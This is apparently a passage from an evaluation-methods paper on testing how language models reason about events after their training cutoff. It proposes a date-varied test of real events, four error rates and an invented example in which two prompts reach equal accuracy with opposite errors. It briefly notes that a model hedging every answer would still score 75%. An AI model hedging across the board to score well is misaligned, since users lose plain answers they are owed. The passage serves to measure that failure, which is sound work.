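Invented events seem to avoid these problems, since no model has read about them. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a test from invented events set in 2030 to 2035, including a World Cup and a typhoon called Kael. The test measures how well models learn new facts, and for that purpose any plausible fact the model hasn't seen will do.

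Invented events are poor tests of whether a model wrongly disbelieves news. Suppose the prompt gives the date as 5 December 2026 and includes a report that Typhoon Kael struck Japan in 2032. A model is right to treat that report as fiction. If the prompt gives the date as 2033 instead, the report could be true, but a model with search would find no record of the typhoon and would still be right to doubt it. Counting these doubts as errors would reward models for believing any report with a late date.

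In Zheng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 72.5% of questions when it used methods that look up facts. According to the paper, this was partly because the methods failed to find the facts and partly because the model abstained even when the facts were present. With the facts placed in the prompt, accuracy on simple questions was about 91%, so the model probably didn't abstain mainly because it disbelieved them. But these models had no search tool, so they couldn't discover that the typhoon was invented.

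Invented private events are less of a problem, because a model has no reason to expect a public record of, for example, a user's exam on Friday. Another option is to disguise real events, as *SocietyBench* (2026) does by changing names and shifting dates. This suits forecasting, but it keeps the model from using its knowledge of when the real event was due, which it needs to compare with the present date.

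Tests built on real events go out of date. Zheng and colleagues point out that one earlier test covers changes from 2021 to 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister, which newer models learned about in training. Lai and Huang suggest keeping the old questions to track changes between models, adding a new set from recent events, and reporting the two scores separately. A combined score could fall just because the new questions are harder.

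There are also few recent events to test a new model on. When Claude Fable 5.1 was released, only two months of events had been settled since its training text ended.

### A proposed test

The combined test proposed here has no results yet. In it, a model answers questions about the same real events under several dates, so that a change in the answer must come from the date.

The test should use about 100 events that had a timetable, with a record of when each stage became public. The model should be asked the same question about each event with the date set to a month before it, the day before, the day after and a year after, and once with no date. Most of the events should fall after the model's cutoff, but some should be ones it already knows about. All supplied dates should be later than the cutoff, because an earlier date would test whether the model can leave out what it already knows,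 which is a different skill. When no date is given, the answer should be correct for the day of the test.

Testers should run each test with and without search. The search version needs pages saved on each supplied date, so it can't use future dates. The version without search can use them, because the right answer depends only on what the model knows and the date in the prompt. For example, a tester in 2026 could give the model a date of June 2028 and ask about a vote due in March 2028. The right answer is that the vote should be over and the model doesn't have the result.

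| Status on the supplied date | Right answer without search | Right answer with search |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before the cutoff | The outcome, stated plainly | The same |
| Settled since the cutoff | It should be over, but the result is unknown | The outcome and its date |
| Under way | What had happened by the cutoff, and that the rest is unknown | The latest stage and its date, with no final result |
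| Planned | The due date, and that it is still to come | The same, with any change of date |
| Cancelled since the cutoff | The due date, and that the model can't confirm it went ahead | That it was cancelled |

Cancelled events test whether a model assumes that every plan is carried out. Romania's run-off election, planned for 8 December 2024, would be a good example for a model whose training text ends that November.

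Tests about events still under way need narrow questions. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which followed a conflict through 42 questions at 11 points in time, notes that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen later. "Had both sides signed a ceasefire by 14 October?" has a fixed answer even if they sign one later. "Is the war over?" is too broad, because people may disagree about the answer for months.

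### What to count

Four rates cover the main errors:

premature closure = pending events reported as decided ÷ answers about pending events

disbelief = true events or dates denied ÷ answers to prompts that mention a true post-cutoff event

outdated answers = superseded facts given as current ÷ answers about facts that have changed since the cutoff

needless hedging = known, settled facts hedged ÷ answers about settled facts the model knows

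The tester should use separate prompts to measure disbelief, such as asking a model whose training text ends before President Seguro's election to write him a letter. Other prompts should contain false reports, because a model that believes everything would have a disbelief rate of zero on the true ones. The tester should also count how often a model reports a cancelled event as having happened, and how often it states a result it has no evidence for, even if the result is correct.

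The tense check is separate because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can state the right year without changing its verbs to match. The tester asks the model for one full sentence about each event at each date. "The vote will take place on 12 March" is right on 11 March but wrong on 13 March. By then, "was due to take place" is right, even if the vote was postponed. The score is the share of sentences whose verb contradicts the supplied date.

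If a model's true error rate is 10%, the rate measured on 100 events has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Asking about the same event under five dates doesn't make it five independent events. The tester should also include arithmetic questions under every date, since their answers don't depend on the date. If accuracy on those questions changes by several points, a similar change in premature closure may be noise.

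Another language model could sort the answers, but people should check many of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues used a model to recognise abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A model that mislabels 12% of answers can't reliably measure an error rate of 5%.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

In an invented example, a tester runs a model with two system prompts and collects 100 answers for each of the four rates. In prompt A, the tester tells the model to assume that a lot of time has passed since its cutoff, and in prompt B, to treat nothing after the cutoff as having happened.

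| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | 40% | 4% |
| Disbelief | 5% | 30% |
| Outdated answers | 9% | 20% |
| Needless hedging | 6% | 6% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Both versions make 60 errors in 400 answers, but prompt A would cause much more trouble for someone following an election, and prompt B would cause more for someone discussing last month's news. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them were about pending events and the rest were split equally among the other groups, accuracy would be 77% with prompt A and 89% with prompt B.

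A model that hedged every answer would make only the fourth error, and would still score 75%.

Even the separate rates can hide a pattern, so the tester should break them down by how far the supplied date is from the event. A premature closure rate of 40% could be an average of 70% the day before an event and 10% a month before. That model would often treat an event due the next day as already over, and a developer could fix this with training examples from the last few days before an event.
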